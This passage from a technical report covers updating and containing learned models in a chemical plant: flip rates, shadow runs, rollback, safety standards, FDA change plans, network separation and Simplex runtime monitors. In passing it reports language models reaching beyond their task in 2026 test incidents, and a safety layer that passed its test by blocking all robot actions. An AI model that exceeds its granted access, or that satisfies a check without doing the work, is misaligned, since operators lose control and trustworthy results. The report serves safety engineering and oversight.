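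The 29% is probably higher than a plant would see. The models were small, they had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the old one got fewer than half of the questions right. Some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Even so, a vendor could not have learned about the 365 lost answers from the average score.

For the soft sensor, the vendor first has to decide which estimates count as right, for example those within 10 ppm of the laboratory result. Some flips will then be due only to scatter in the laboratory results.

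People and software may also have adapted to the old errors. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found that in machine-learning systems with millions of users, other code often depended on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Engineers had to keep old versions running beside new ones, which delayed security fixes. In the example plant, an operator who has learned to add 15 ppm on hot days will overestimate impurity after the correction unless somebody tells them.

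### Training for fewer negative flips

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one where the old one was right. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on image classifiers. The old model recognised half the categories in a dataset, and the new one had to learn all of them.

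The method makes training harder in a way that forces the model to separate the old categories more clearly. The model also learns from the old version and a new one trained in the ordinary way. The results below are for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

| Training method | Negative flip rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 32.9% |
| Imitating eight new models and the old one | 7.61% | 32.1% |
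| Ricci and colleagues, first variant | 6.09% | 32.8% |
| Ricci and colleagues, second variant | 6.02% | 34.1% |

The first variant removed a third of the flips without reducing overall accuracy. It required training one extra model, which takes little compute for a soft sensor but a great deal for a large language model. The results may not carry over to industrial measurements.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions other approaches, including setting a maximum flip rate during training and choosing between the old and new answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried the latter by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one of their three reported examples, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. A plant using a hosted model could do this only until the supplier retired the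 old version.

Another remedy is to average the weights of the old and new versions. For a soft sensor with a linear formula, this gives estimates halfway between the two, so half of the hot-running error would remain.

### How many tests a correction needs

If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* clean tests is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that gives a simple rule:

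*95% upper bound* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a vendor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the vendor needs about 47,000 in total. The tests must also resemble real use, so 30,000 slight rewordings of one question would prove very little.

At two laboratory samples a day, the example plant would take 41 years to collect 30,000 results for the soft sensor, which is longer than it will operate. Even with no failures, the 2,900 samples between two shutdowns can show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An operator who marks one of the adviser's answers a minute would need 500 hours to mark 30,000. The count starts again with every new version, because clean results for the old version don't show that the new one is safe.

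Comparing the two versions can avoid much of this work. An engineer can run both soft sensors on all 2.1 million stored readings from the past four years without needing any laboratory results. If they differ only above 170 °C, the old sensor's record still applies below that temperature, and the engineer can concentrate on operation above it. This is a strong argument for the guaranteed repair, which by design changes nothing below 170 °C, whereas retraining could change any of the 2.1 million estimates.

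Comparing the old and new versions is also an efficient way to find common negative flips. If the new version fails on 2% of the cases the old one got right, testing 150 such cases would reveal at least one flip about 95% of the time. Finding rare, dangerous flips would still take thousands of tests.

### When the correction is a new model

Language model developers often correct a model's behaviour by releasing a new version that also contains many other changes. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, a plant that needed six months to approve each update would have received two more before it finished approving the first.

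Suppliers seldom list behavioural faults one by one, so it is hard to tell how often a new version is meant to correct a particular fault. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not given enough information about its changes to GPT-4o.

When a correction comes only in a new base model, the adviser's vendor has a difficult choice. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice for companies that adapt general models to an industry. If the vendor keeps adjusting the old base model, it misses the new model's improvements, and repeated adjustments gradually make a model less able to learn. If it moves to the new base model, it has to rebuild the specialised abilities. Jiang and colleagues looked at more than 20 industry-specific models and found that developers rarely have a reusable procedure for such updates.

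The vendor can reuse its training examples, approved answers and test questions with the next base model. But correcting one wrong answer about a pump can mean the plant receives an entirely new model, which needs the full set of tests before operators can rely on it.

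## Approving and installing an update

The vendor has retrained the soft sensor so that it reads correctly above 170 °C. The new version still has to be installed in the example plant, where operators rely on the old one every minute. The times in this schedule are invented, but the order of the steps is common in industry.

| Step | Time | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | 1 week | Nobody can say which fault it corrects |
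| Impact analysis | 2 weeks | An alarm or controller depends on the old readings |
| Offline test | 2 weeks | Unexplained differences below 170 °C |
| Shadow run | 3 months | Estimates further from the laboratory results than before |
| Limited use | 1 month | Operators or laboratory results contradict it |
| Full use | Until the next version | A rollback condition that the owner set in advance |

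### The request and the impact analysis

A change request names the fault, the running version, the proposed version and the person who will decide. The federal process safety rule already requires US plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for such changes. They must consider how a change affects safety and must train the affected workers before it takes effect.

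The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the old one's specification. The owner shouldn't treat a retrained sensor as one, even if the vendor argues that it has the same inputs and output, because it gives different readings from the old version under the same conditions.

For the impact analysis, an engineer lists everything that uses the estimate. On hot days the new estimate will be 15 ppm higher, so the 160 ppm alarm will sound more often. A controller that uses the estimate would start to cool the process. Operators who have learned to add 15 ppm in their heads must stop doing so on the day of the switch.

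The offline test then compares both versions on stored readings, as described in the previous section.

### How long a shadow run takes

In a shadow run, a spare PC runs the new version on the same live readings as the old one but only logs the new version's estimates. Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2024) describe this in *MLOps for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* as a way to make model updates more reliable in chemical plants. They draw on their own projects and don't report how many bad updates shadow runs have caught.

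One month gives the example plant 43,200 pairs of estimates and 60 laboratory results. That is enough to find a wrong unit or a program that slowly fills the PC's memory. Rare conditions take much longer. Suppose a cooling fault pushes the process above 180 °C twice a year on average, at random times. The chance of seeing at least one in *t* years is:

*chance* = 1 − e^(−2*t*)

| Length of shadow run | Chance of at least one cooling fault |
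|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% |
| 3 months | 39% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 86% |
| 18 months | 95% |

A single cooling fault is also weak evidence, and the plant must run for just over three years to have a 95% chance of three faults. If an event happens once in ten years on average, the plant must run for 30 years, its whole life, to have a 95% chance of the event happening at least once.

Replaying stored data can help more than a longer run. The plant has probably had about eight cooling faults in the past four years, and an engineer can replay them all in minutes. But if each lasted three hours, only about two will have a laboratory result. In the other six, the engineer can see that the versions disagree but not which was right. The extra samples that operators should take during hot running would fix this.

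A shadow run also can't show how the plant responds to the new version. This matters a great deal for a learned controller, because the old controller is still moving the valves, but little for a sensor whose estimates only appear on a screen. At ENEOS, operators therefore spent six months entering the model's settings by hand before the model took control.

### What simulation can replace

A simulator can produce a thousand cooling faults in an afternoon, including ones too dangerous to try on real equipment. It is good for checking how the sensor responds when a thermometer fails, or whether the alarm reaches the right screen.

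A simulator is limited by the knowledge put into it. One learned from plant data, like the one Yokogawa uses to train its controllers, has the same shortage of hot-running data as the sensor. One based on chemical and physical equations can go further, but somebody has to check it against real events. Those checks could start with the two cooling faults that have laboratory results.

The results of simulated tests also depend on what engineers choose to score. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a safety layer to block dangerous movements by simulated robots. It cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding the robots' actions, and the robots never completed any of the tasks. The acceptance test counted violations but not completed work. A soft sensor that sounded its alarm all day would likewise pass a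 test that counted only missed alarms.

### Signed packages and two partitions

The vendor should send the weights, scaling, thresholds and runtime in one signed package, so that nobody can install one without the others. The PC checks the signature before it installs anything. It should also check that the package names this plant and the version it replaces. The vendor has 40 customers, each with its own tuned copy, and a package for the wrong plant would still have a valid signature.

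Many devices store two complete versions of their software in separate parts of their storage, called partitions. The installation then works like this:

1. The old version keeps running from partition A while the PC copies the new one to partition B.
2. The PC restarts from B and marks it as on trial.
3. The new version has ten minutes to confirm that it has started, that its instruments respond and that it reproduces the stored test estimates.
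4. Without that confirmation, the PC restarts from A by itself.
5. With it, B becomes the normal partition, and A keeps the old version.

This protects the plant against a power cut during installation or a program that won't start, but not against wrong estimates, because a sensor that reads 15 ppm low on hot days can still start up normally. The owner should therefore leave partition A unchanged until laboratory results have confirmed the new version's estimates.

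Two things can prevent the owner from going back to the old version. The new version may convert a shared settings file into a format that the old one can't read. Some devices also block the installation of older software, so that attackers can't bring back a version with known flaws. The owner should test reinstalling the old version on the spare PC before installing the update on the main one.

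The restart leaves operators without estimates for a few minutes. *Dynamic Deployment of Fault Detection Models* (Mailer, 2023) tested three ways to avoid this gap. In two, the new version starts alongside the old one, and the system then redirects the data to it. In the third, the system replaces several running copies one at a time. In Mailer's prototype, all three were faster than stopping the system and replacing the model by hand, though which was best depended on the use.

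### Limited use and rollback

After the installation, the main PC runs the new version and the spare PC runs the old one. For a month, the operators see both estimates, and the alarm sounds if either exceeds 160 ppm. The update therefore can't prevent an alarm that the old version would have given, but it may cause extra ones.

The owner should write down the conditions for rollback before the switch, when nobody has a reason to defend the new version. One possible condition is two laboratory results in a row more than 15 ppm from the estimate. With independent errors and the usual scatter of 6 ppm, this would happen by chance about once in nine years. If the new version were always wrong by 15 ppm, it would take about three days on average.

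Qin and colleagues measured how well automatic checks work for retrained robot skills, again in simulation. Their approval test stopped all 12 versions they had deliberately made worse, but also rejected 22.5% of the good ones. A separate detector, which looked for a drop in performance after release, caught nine of 12 bad versions. Twelve cases are too few to show that the approval test is reliable, since a test that misses a fifth of bad versions could still stop 12 in a row. The plant's rates will differ, but a stricter test will reject more good updates there too. If the plant could install updates only during its seven shutdowns, each wrong rejection could delay an update by four years.

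Returning to an old model is less certain to work than returning to old software because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the model's accuracy depends on conditions that may have changed since its training. If the plant has installed a new catalyst, the old sensor may be worse than the faulty new one. Running the old version on the spare PC shows whether it is still usable. Faubel and colleagues suggest keeping a simpler backup model that is less accurate but needs fewer instruments. After a rollback, somebody must also tell the operators to start adding 15 ppm again.

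### When the software has a safety function

A safety function prevents an accident, for example by stopping the feed when a reactor overheats. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the electronics and software behind such functions, and process plants mostly use IEC 61511, which builds on it. The standards define four safety integrity levels (SIL). If a function is needed only occasionally, SIL 1 allows it to fail up to one in ten times, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

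Under IEC 61508, engineers may change certified software only after an authorised request and an impact analysis. They then return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and repeat the work from there. At the higher safety integrity levels, the recommended techniques include revalidating the complete system.

With an ordinary program, the impact analysis can show that a correction doesn't affect most other parts. After retraining, engineers usually have to conclude that the change affects the whole model, because nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights. The guaranteed repair described in the previous section suits this analysis much better, because an engineer can prove that it changes nothing at or below 170 °C.

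Testing can't easily show that an updated model is reliable enough for a safety function. SIL 2 requires the function to fail in fewer than one in 100 of the cases where it is needed, which takes about 300 trials without a failure to show. A plant with two cooling faults a year would need 150 years to collect that many, and retraining the model would restart the count. Most of the trials would have to be run in a simulator, and somebody would first have to show that the simulator is accurate.

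The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little guidance on AI beyond advising against its use for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are enough for the third. The report sets no requirements, so the committee has been working on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.

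The usual solution is to keep the learned model out of the safety function, as ENEOS did by leaving its interlocks in place. But if the plant's risk assessment relies on operators preventing an accident by responding to the 160 ppm alarm, the soft sensor has become part of the protection, even if the owner has formally kept it separate.

### European rules on modified products

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective devices that alter the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining a model would seldom meet all these conditions, but an owner who retrains a vendor's model should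 check whether it does.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether this includes models that stop learning before installation. The regulation probably doesn't apply to the soft sensor unless the sensor is part of a machine's safety system.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a vendor that writes "periodic retraining on new plant data" can't be sure this is detailed enough.

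The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems also gives some vendors a reason to avoid updates. A significant design change ends the exemption, so a vendor could leave a known fault uncorrected to avoid a full assessment. Retraining on better data may not count as a significant design change, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it because of the risk of losing the exemption.

### Changes approved in advance

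The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer to this problem. The maker of a medical device, such as software that finds tumours in scans, normally needs the agency's permission for each significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without asking again.

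According to FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes, the method for making them and their effects. The table below summarises details from the version it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and from a webinar about that version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The last column adapts these details to the soft sensor.

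| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Possible version for the soft sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific, testable changes; whether they are automatic or manual, and for all devices or only some | Manual retraining on this plant's laboratory results, with the same instruments |
| Modification protocol | For each change: data management, retraining, performance tests with limits set in advance, and update procedure | At least 60 new hot samples; estimates up to 170 °C within 2 ppm of the original; three-month shadow run |
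| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, and how the protocol limits the risks | More alarms in hot running; operators need new instructions |

The FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable: better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of input, and certain changes in use, such as adding a patient group within the approved population. It also recommends a table that links each change to the relevant part of the protocol.

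In an example from the webinar, software highlights possible cancers during an examination with an imaging drug. The plan lets the maker speed up detection if accuracy stays above fixed limits. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but a version for a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan doesn't mention doses.

The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device, which stops small losses from adding up. If each soft sensor update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to be 2 ppm worse, the tenth update could be 20 ppm worse than the original.

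If a retrained model misses the limits, the maker can't relax them. The FDA treats doing so as a deviation from the plan, and releasing the model anyway would probably require a new submission. The agency can seize devices that makers sell in breach of their plans. It also recommends that makers use labels to tell users about the plan and describe the changes made under it.

### Uptake and evaluation

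Few makers have used the option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown.

Other counts differ, but by any of them most makers don't use plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. Together these make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The radiology study had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its published summaries for nine of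 34 devices, which may explain some of the difference.

The same study found that the public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. These studies count plans and check documents, so they don't show whether devices with plans are safer.

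Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if any of these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of its authors work for Fibresolve's maker.

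The new version found 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. It met the plan's requirement of being no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new one was right on eight of these and wrong on two, so there were two negative flips. An eight-to-two split could easily be due to chance.

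The test therefore shows that the update did no serious harm, but is little evidence of an improvement. Ten percentage points is also a generous margin. A soft sensor could meet a similar limit on average while getting much worse during hot running, so its plan needs a separate limit for those conditions.

### Vehicle software updates

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for updating vehicle software, and in the EU it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before each update, it must check whether the changes affect anything the authorities approved and which vehicles the update suits. An identification number links the approved functions to their software versions. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish, and it must return to the previous version or a safe state if the update fails. The manufacturer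 must also inform the owner.

Most of this would work in a plant. An owner would learn more from an identification number that changes whenever approved behaviour changes than from "Version 2" on an invoice.

The approval system would transfer less well. A car maker can get one approval for thousands of nearly identical cars, while the soft sensor's vendor has 40 different versions. A driver can also park during an update, whereas a plant may have to keep running. Most importantly, the regulation covers how a manufacturer manages and delivers updates but has no test for whether a retrained model gives better answers.

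The FDA's plan does include such tests, but no agency would approve a plan like this for an ordinary soft sensor. The vendor and owner could instead attach the plan to their contract and pay an independent engineer to review it. The plan would still cover only changes that somebody foresaw, a criticism that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) makes of plans for medical AI.

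A plan for the hosted adviser would be harder to write, because its vendor can't describe a base model that doesn't exist yet. The FDA has the same difficulty with generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental health devices, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific the planned changes can be and what limits automatic updates need.

### Freezing a model or updating it regularly

Many makers avoid these questions by never changing an approved model. According to Freyer and colleagues, the cost of reassessment often leads makers of medical AI to sell a fixed model. *AEGIS* likewise describes marketed medical models as generally locked.

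There are good reasons to freeze the soft sensor too. Its laboratory record stays relevant, the operators know its weaknesses, and nobody has to spend five months approving a replacement. Each update also adds risk. If one update in 20 introduces a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault over the plant's life is 77% with 29 yearly updates and 19% with four updates.

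Drift is the main argument against freezing the model. If the sensor's error grows by 3 ppm a year, it passes 10 ppm after about three years and four months, before the next planned shutdown. A plant that never updates also loses the ability to update, because after 12 years the engineers who approved the first version may have left and the tools for building a new one may no longer run.

Freezing suits a stable process with few laboratory results, where a new version would be hard to test. Regular updates make more sense if feedstocks or catalysts change often, the laboratory measures frequently and the old version is easy to restore. The need for frequent updates doesn't justify letting the sensor retrain itself while it runs. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats such online learning as an alternative to offline maintenance, but it would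 bypass most of the checks in this section. People start the retraining in all three industrial examples that Faubel and colleagues describe. The researchers also found that users trust a model more if they choose it themselves, although this slows updates.

The example plant should probably keep the approved version until there is evidence that it needs replacing, such as a drift alarm, a fault report from the vendor or a change to the process. The engineers should still rehearse the whole update at every planned shutdown, using the spare PC and a retrained version they may never install. This would keep the tools working and the engineers in practice, and would show how much a newly trained model differs from the one in use.

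## Running a model that cannot be updated

An owner can rehearse updates for years and still find that nobody can supply one. Suppose the soft sensor's vendor closes in year 13, and the vendor's escrow deposit turns out to lack the training data. The owner could train a replacement on the plant's own laboratory results, but collecting enough hot samples may take years. Until then, the plant has to run a model its engineers know is faulty.

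Owners have long had this problem with control equipment. They usually put a protective measure, called a compensating control, around the faulty component instead of repairing it.

### Protecting equipment without a patch

Most owners start by dividing the network. Under the industrial security standard IEC 62443, engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define the permitted connections between them, called conduits. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (2026) and seven partner agencies recommend isolating unsupported devices, placing up-to-date equipment between them and any outside system, and logging all traffic. They also advise starting every connection from inside the plant and, where possible, keeping it open only while somebody needs it.

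The owner can then allow only known connections. A controller usually exchanges data with the same few machines for years, whereas an office computer contacts thousands of addresses. Lee (2026) recommends using this predictability in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*. If the soft sensor's PC needs only the historian, the control system and one engineer's workstation, a firewall can reject everything else. Huff and colleagues found that attackers need no action by a user to exploit 74% of the known exploited flaws relevant to plants, so separating networks protects a plant much more than training staff does.

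Virtual patching puts a filter in front of an unpatched device to block traffic that matches a known attack. According to Fortinet's product documentation, its filter identifies the device, looks up the device's flaws, downloads rules for them and applies the rules to the device's traffic. The device doesn't have to restart, so the owner can apply a virtual patch between shutdowns.

TXOne Networks, which sells such filters, overstates their protection when it advertises that the exploit "cannot reach" the unpatched system. Missouri State University's *Intrusion Prevention Systems Fail to Spot AET Attacks* (2013) describes a test in which researchers disguised attacks on two old flaws and sent them through products from nine vendors. For one flaw, the weakest product let through 184 attacks, or 6.69%, and the best let through two. Today's products may do better, but a filter still has to recognise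 an attack before it can block it. Filters can also disrupt control or safety messages, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Intrusion Prevention* (2019) warns owners to configure them to avoid this.

Disconnecting the equipment completely may be less safe than it sounds. Lee warns that staff and contractors often bridge such gaps with temporary connections that become semi-permanent. This seems likely to happen at least once in the example plant's remaining 17 years.

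### What network protection does about a wrong estimate

Network protection can limit the effects of the soft sensor's fault, though it can't prevent the fault itself. A firewall that parses the industrial protocol can let the sensor's PC read from a controller but block its write commands. The estimate then can't move a valve directly, whatever the software on the PC does.

Separation is more useful with a language model, which may try to reach systems outside its task, as models did in the 2026 test incidents. CISA and its co-authors prefer that the plant push data out to an AI system rather than give it lasting access to the control network.

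| Measure | Unpatched security flaw | Soft sensor reads low | Language model reaches beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Known connections only | Helps | Helps only by blocking commands to valves | Helps |
| Virtual patching | Helps against known attacks | No effect | Helps only if the model uses a known attack |

### Limits on values and rates of change

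Suppose a learned controller sets a steam valve. Engineers can limit how far the valve moves in a minute and then keep the result within a fixed range:

*v* = *u* + max(−*r*, min(*r*, *m* − *u*))

*new setting* = min(*high*, max(*low*, *v*))

*m* is the setting the model outputs, *u* is the current setting and *r* is the largest permitted move. The valve is at 55%, its range is 40% to 70%, and it may move two percentage points a minute. If the model's output drops to 0%, the valve is at 53% after one minute and stops at 40% after about eight. The rate limit gives operators time to react, and the range limits how far the valve can go.

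Fixed limits can also block a correct setting. If the heat exchanger gets dirty and the process needs the valve at 75%, a range that engineers chose for a clean exchanger will hold the valve at 70%. Somebody has to review the limits as the plant changes.

### A wrong reading that passes every check

Suppose the plant also makes a cheaper grade of product, with its own soft sensor and an impurity limit of 1.0%. The true impurity has slowly risen to 1.4%, but the sensor reports 0.8%.

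| Check | Passes if | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Estimate is between 0.2% and 2.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Rate of change | Estimate moves less than 0.05 points a minute | 0.01 points | Pass |
| Frozen reading | Estimate has changed in the past ten minutes | Changed | Pass |
| Product limit | Estimate is no more than 1.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Laboratory | Result is within 0.2 points of the estimate | 0.6 points apart | Fail |

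Tightening the range wouldn't help, because the sensor also reports 0.8% when the product really is that pure. The error stays hidden until the next laboratory sample, up to 12 hours later. A drift chart wouldn't reveal it sooner, because it uses the same samples.

If the plant makes ten tonnes an hour, it could produce 120 tonnes of bad product before that sample, or 60 tonnes on average if the fault starts at a random time. To bring 60 tonnes at 1.4% down to the limit, the owner would have to blend it with 120 tonnes at 0.8%.

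Sampling every four hours would cut the worst case to 40 tonnes but require four more tests a day. A second estimate from different instruments, such as a density meter, could reveal the disagreement within minutes, as long as it doesn't depend on the same faulty thermometer. The plant could also hold the product in a tank until the laboratory approves it. If engineers know that the sensor can read 0.6 points low, operators can treat an estimate of 0.4% as the limit and pay for the extra steam.

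### Reducing a model to advice

The owner can also disconnect a learned controller from the valves and let operators decide whether to follow its recommendations, as ENEOS did for the first six months. This matters most when the effects of a mistake develop quickly. CISA and its co-authors warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

It does little about the 0.8% reading. An operator who sees a normal value has no reason to intervene, so the error still affects the process through the operator's decisions. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses, but staff can't see or hear a 0.6-point difference in impurity.

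Manual control also takes work. At ENEOS, it had meant about 96 rounds of valve adjustments a day. Operators might accept that for a week, but over 17 years they would probably start approving the model's settings without checking them.

### An independent safety system

A safety system with its own instruments, logic and valves can stop the feed when a reactor overheats, whatever the model recommends. The system has to be independent in practice. If it shares a thermometer with the model and that thermometer reads 3 °C low, the reactor will be 3 °C over the limit before the system acts. It also protects only against the dangers that engineers designed it for. It would not respond to product with 1.4% impurity, for example, which may be unsaleable even if nothing overheated.

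A bad controller is still dangerous in a plant with a safety system. Suppose the safety system fails one time in ten, the worst that SIL 1 allows. If the plant needs it once every ten years, an accident happens about once a century, but that rises to about once a decade if a faulty model drives the plant to the trip point every year.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, rather than stopping the process as a safety system usually does. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and applied it to a plasma process for depositing thin films.

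Suppose a learned model controls a reactor that must stay at or below 185 °C. The backup controller turns off the heating and opens the cooling. Each minute, this reduces the rate of temperature rise by *a* = 0.5 °C per minute. If the backup takes over when the temperature is *T* and rising at *R* °C per minute, the temperature will peak at *T* + *R*² / (2*a*). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a car's stopping distance, which is calculated the same way, as its main example.

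The safe region contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the plant within its limits. Before each command takes effect, a monitor predicts the temperature *T*′ and rate *R*′ one control cycle ahead. While the temperature is rising, the switching condition is:

*keep the model in charge only if* *T*′ + *R*′² / (2*a*) ≤ 185 − *margin*

For example, a monitor might check a reactor once a minute against a limit of 185 °C, with no safety margin. The reactor is at 180 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute, and the backup could still stop the rise at 184 °C. If the model keeps heating at the same rate for another minute, the reactor will reach 182 °C, and the backup could then stop the rise only at 186 °C. The monitor therefore switches to the backup now, although the temperature is still 5 °C below the limit.

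### Computing the safe region

A real reactor has many temperatures, pressures and flows that affect each other, so its safe region is harder to find. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the classic method. Engineers approximate the plant with linear equations and design a backup controller for them. They then look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity *V* that always falls while the backup is running. The safe region is all states where *V* is at most *c*, with *c* set as high as possible without letting in a state that breaks a limit. Because *V* only falls, the plant stays in this region while the backup is running.

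Engineers can choose the margin by working out the furthest the plant's state could move in one cycle, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

For complex plants, finding a large safe region in advance can be impractical. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup controller at every cycle. It then accepts the model's command only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small region that engineers know is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with these checks, engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe.

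Regions computed in advance are often much too small. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combined calculations made in advance with live ones for a balancing pendulum and produced a usable region 227% larger than an earlier method's. The earlier method would therefore have switched to the backup needlessly in more than two-thirds of that region.

### How the safe region goes out of date

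The guarantee holds only while the plant behaves like the equations. Suppose deposits in the cooling system halve *a* to 0.25. If the temperature is 180 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute, the backup now stops the rise at 188 °C, which is 3 °C above the limit. A monitor that still uses 0.5 calculates 184 °C and classifies the state as safe.

Engineers could assume the dirty cooler from the start, but the monitor would then switch more often while the cooler is clean. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) presents a way to extend the known safe region with data from operation. That would reduce needless switches, but the region must also shrink as the plant ages. Although the model can stay unchanged for 17 years, the owner should test the backup controller after every shutdown and at intervals in between, and update the safe region by putting the measured value of *a* into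 the monitor.

The monitor also needs correct measurements, so it should use direct ones where possible. If it relied on the impurity sensor that reports 0.8%, it would leave the model in control. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design does not cover a crash that disables the monitor or the backup. A plant should therefore run the monitor and the backup on a PLC and keep the learned model on a separate PC.

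### How well automatic takeovers have worked

The best operating record comes from the US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 when it predicts a crash into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 pilots and ten aircraft since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98%, which presumably also counts failures outside recoveries.

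An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that earlier F-16s had six warning systems, but the accident rate hadn't changed. The systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

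A chemical plant would have trouble matching this record. An F-16's flight behaviour is well understood and similar across hundreds of aircraft, while a reactor may be the only one of its kind, and its behaviour changes as it gets dirty.

Learned backup controllers have done less well. In the robot experiments of *SafeExplorer* (2026), the backup controlled the robot for 8% to 28% of training steps, depending on the robot, and failed in 0.2% to 8.7% of its interventions. The robots were still learning, so their main controllers probably needed the backup more often than a finished model would. But a failure rate as high as 8.7% shows why the backup should be simple enough to verify.

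There is little evidence from plants. Nobody had to take over during the ENEOS trial, so it provides little information about how well fixed limits work when a model goes wrong. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) tested a method for deciding when a learned controller may replace conventional control, using a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical process. The paper describes real deployments in process control as still rare.

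Even a very accurate monitor can cause many needless switches. A monitor that checks every minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so if one check in 100,000 is wrong, the plant gets about five needless switches a year. If a real emergency happens once every two years, about ten in 11 switches would be needless, and operators might disable the monitor, as pilots disabled the old warnings.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the model. If they do so immediately, the plant may alternate rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its valves. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one in which the backup stays in charge permanently and nobody corrects the model. The paper proposes retraining the model after a switch, but the owner of an unsupported model can't do that, so the same conditions will cause the same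 switch every time.

### Whether containment can replace updating

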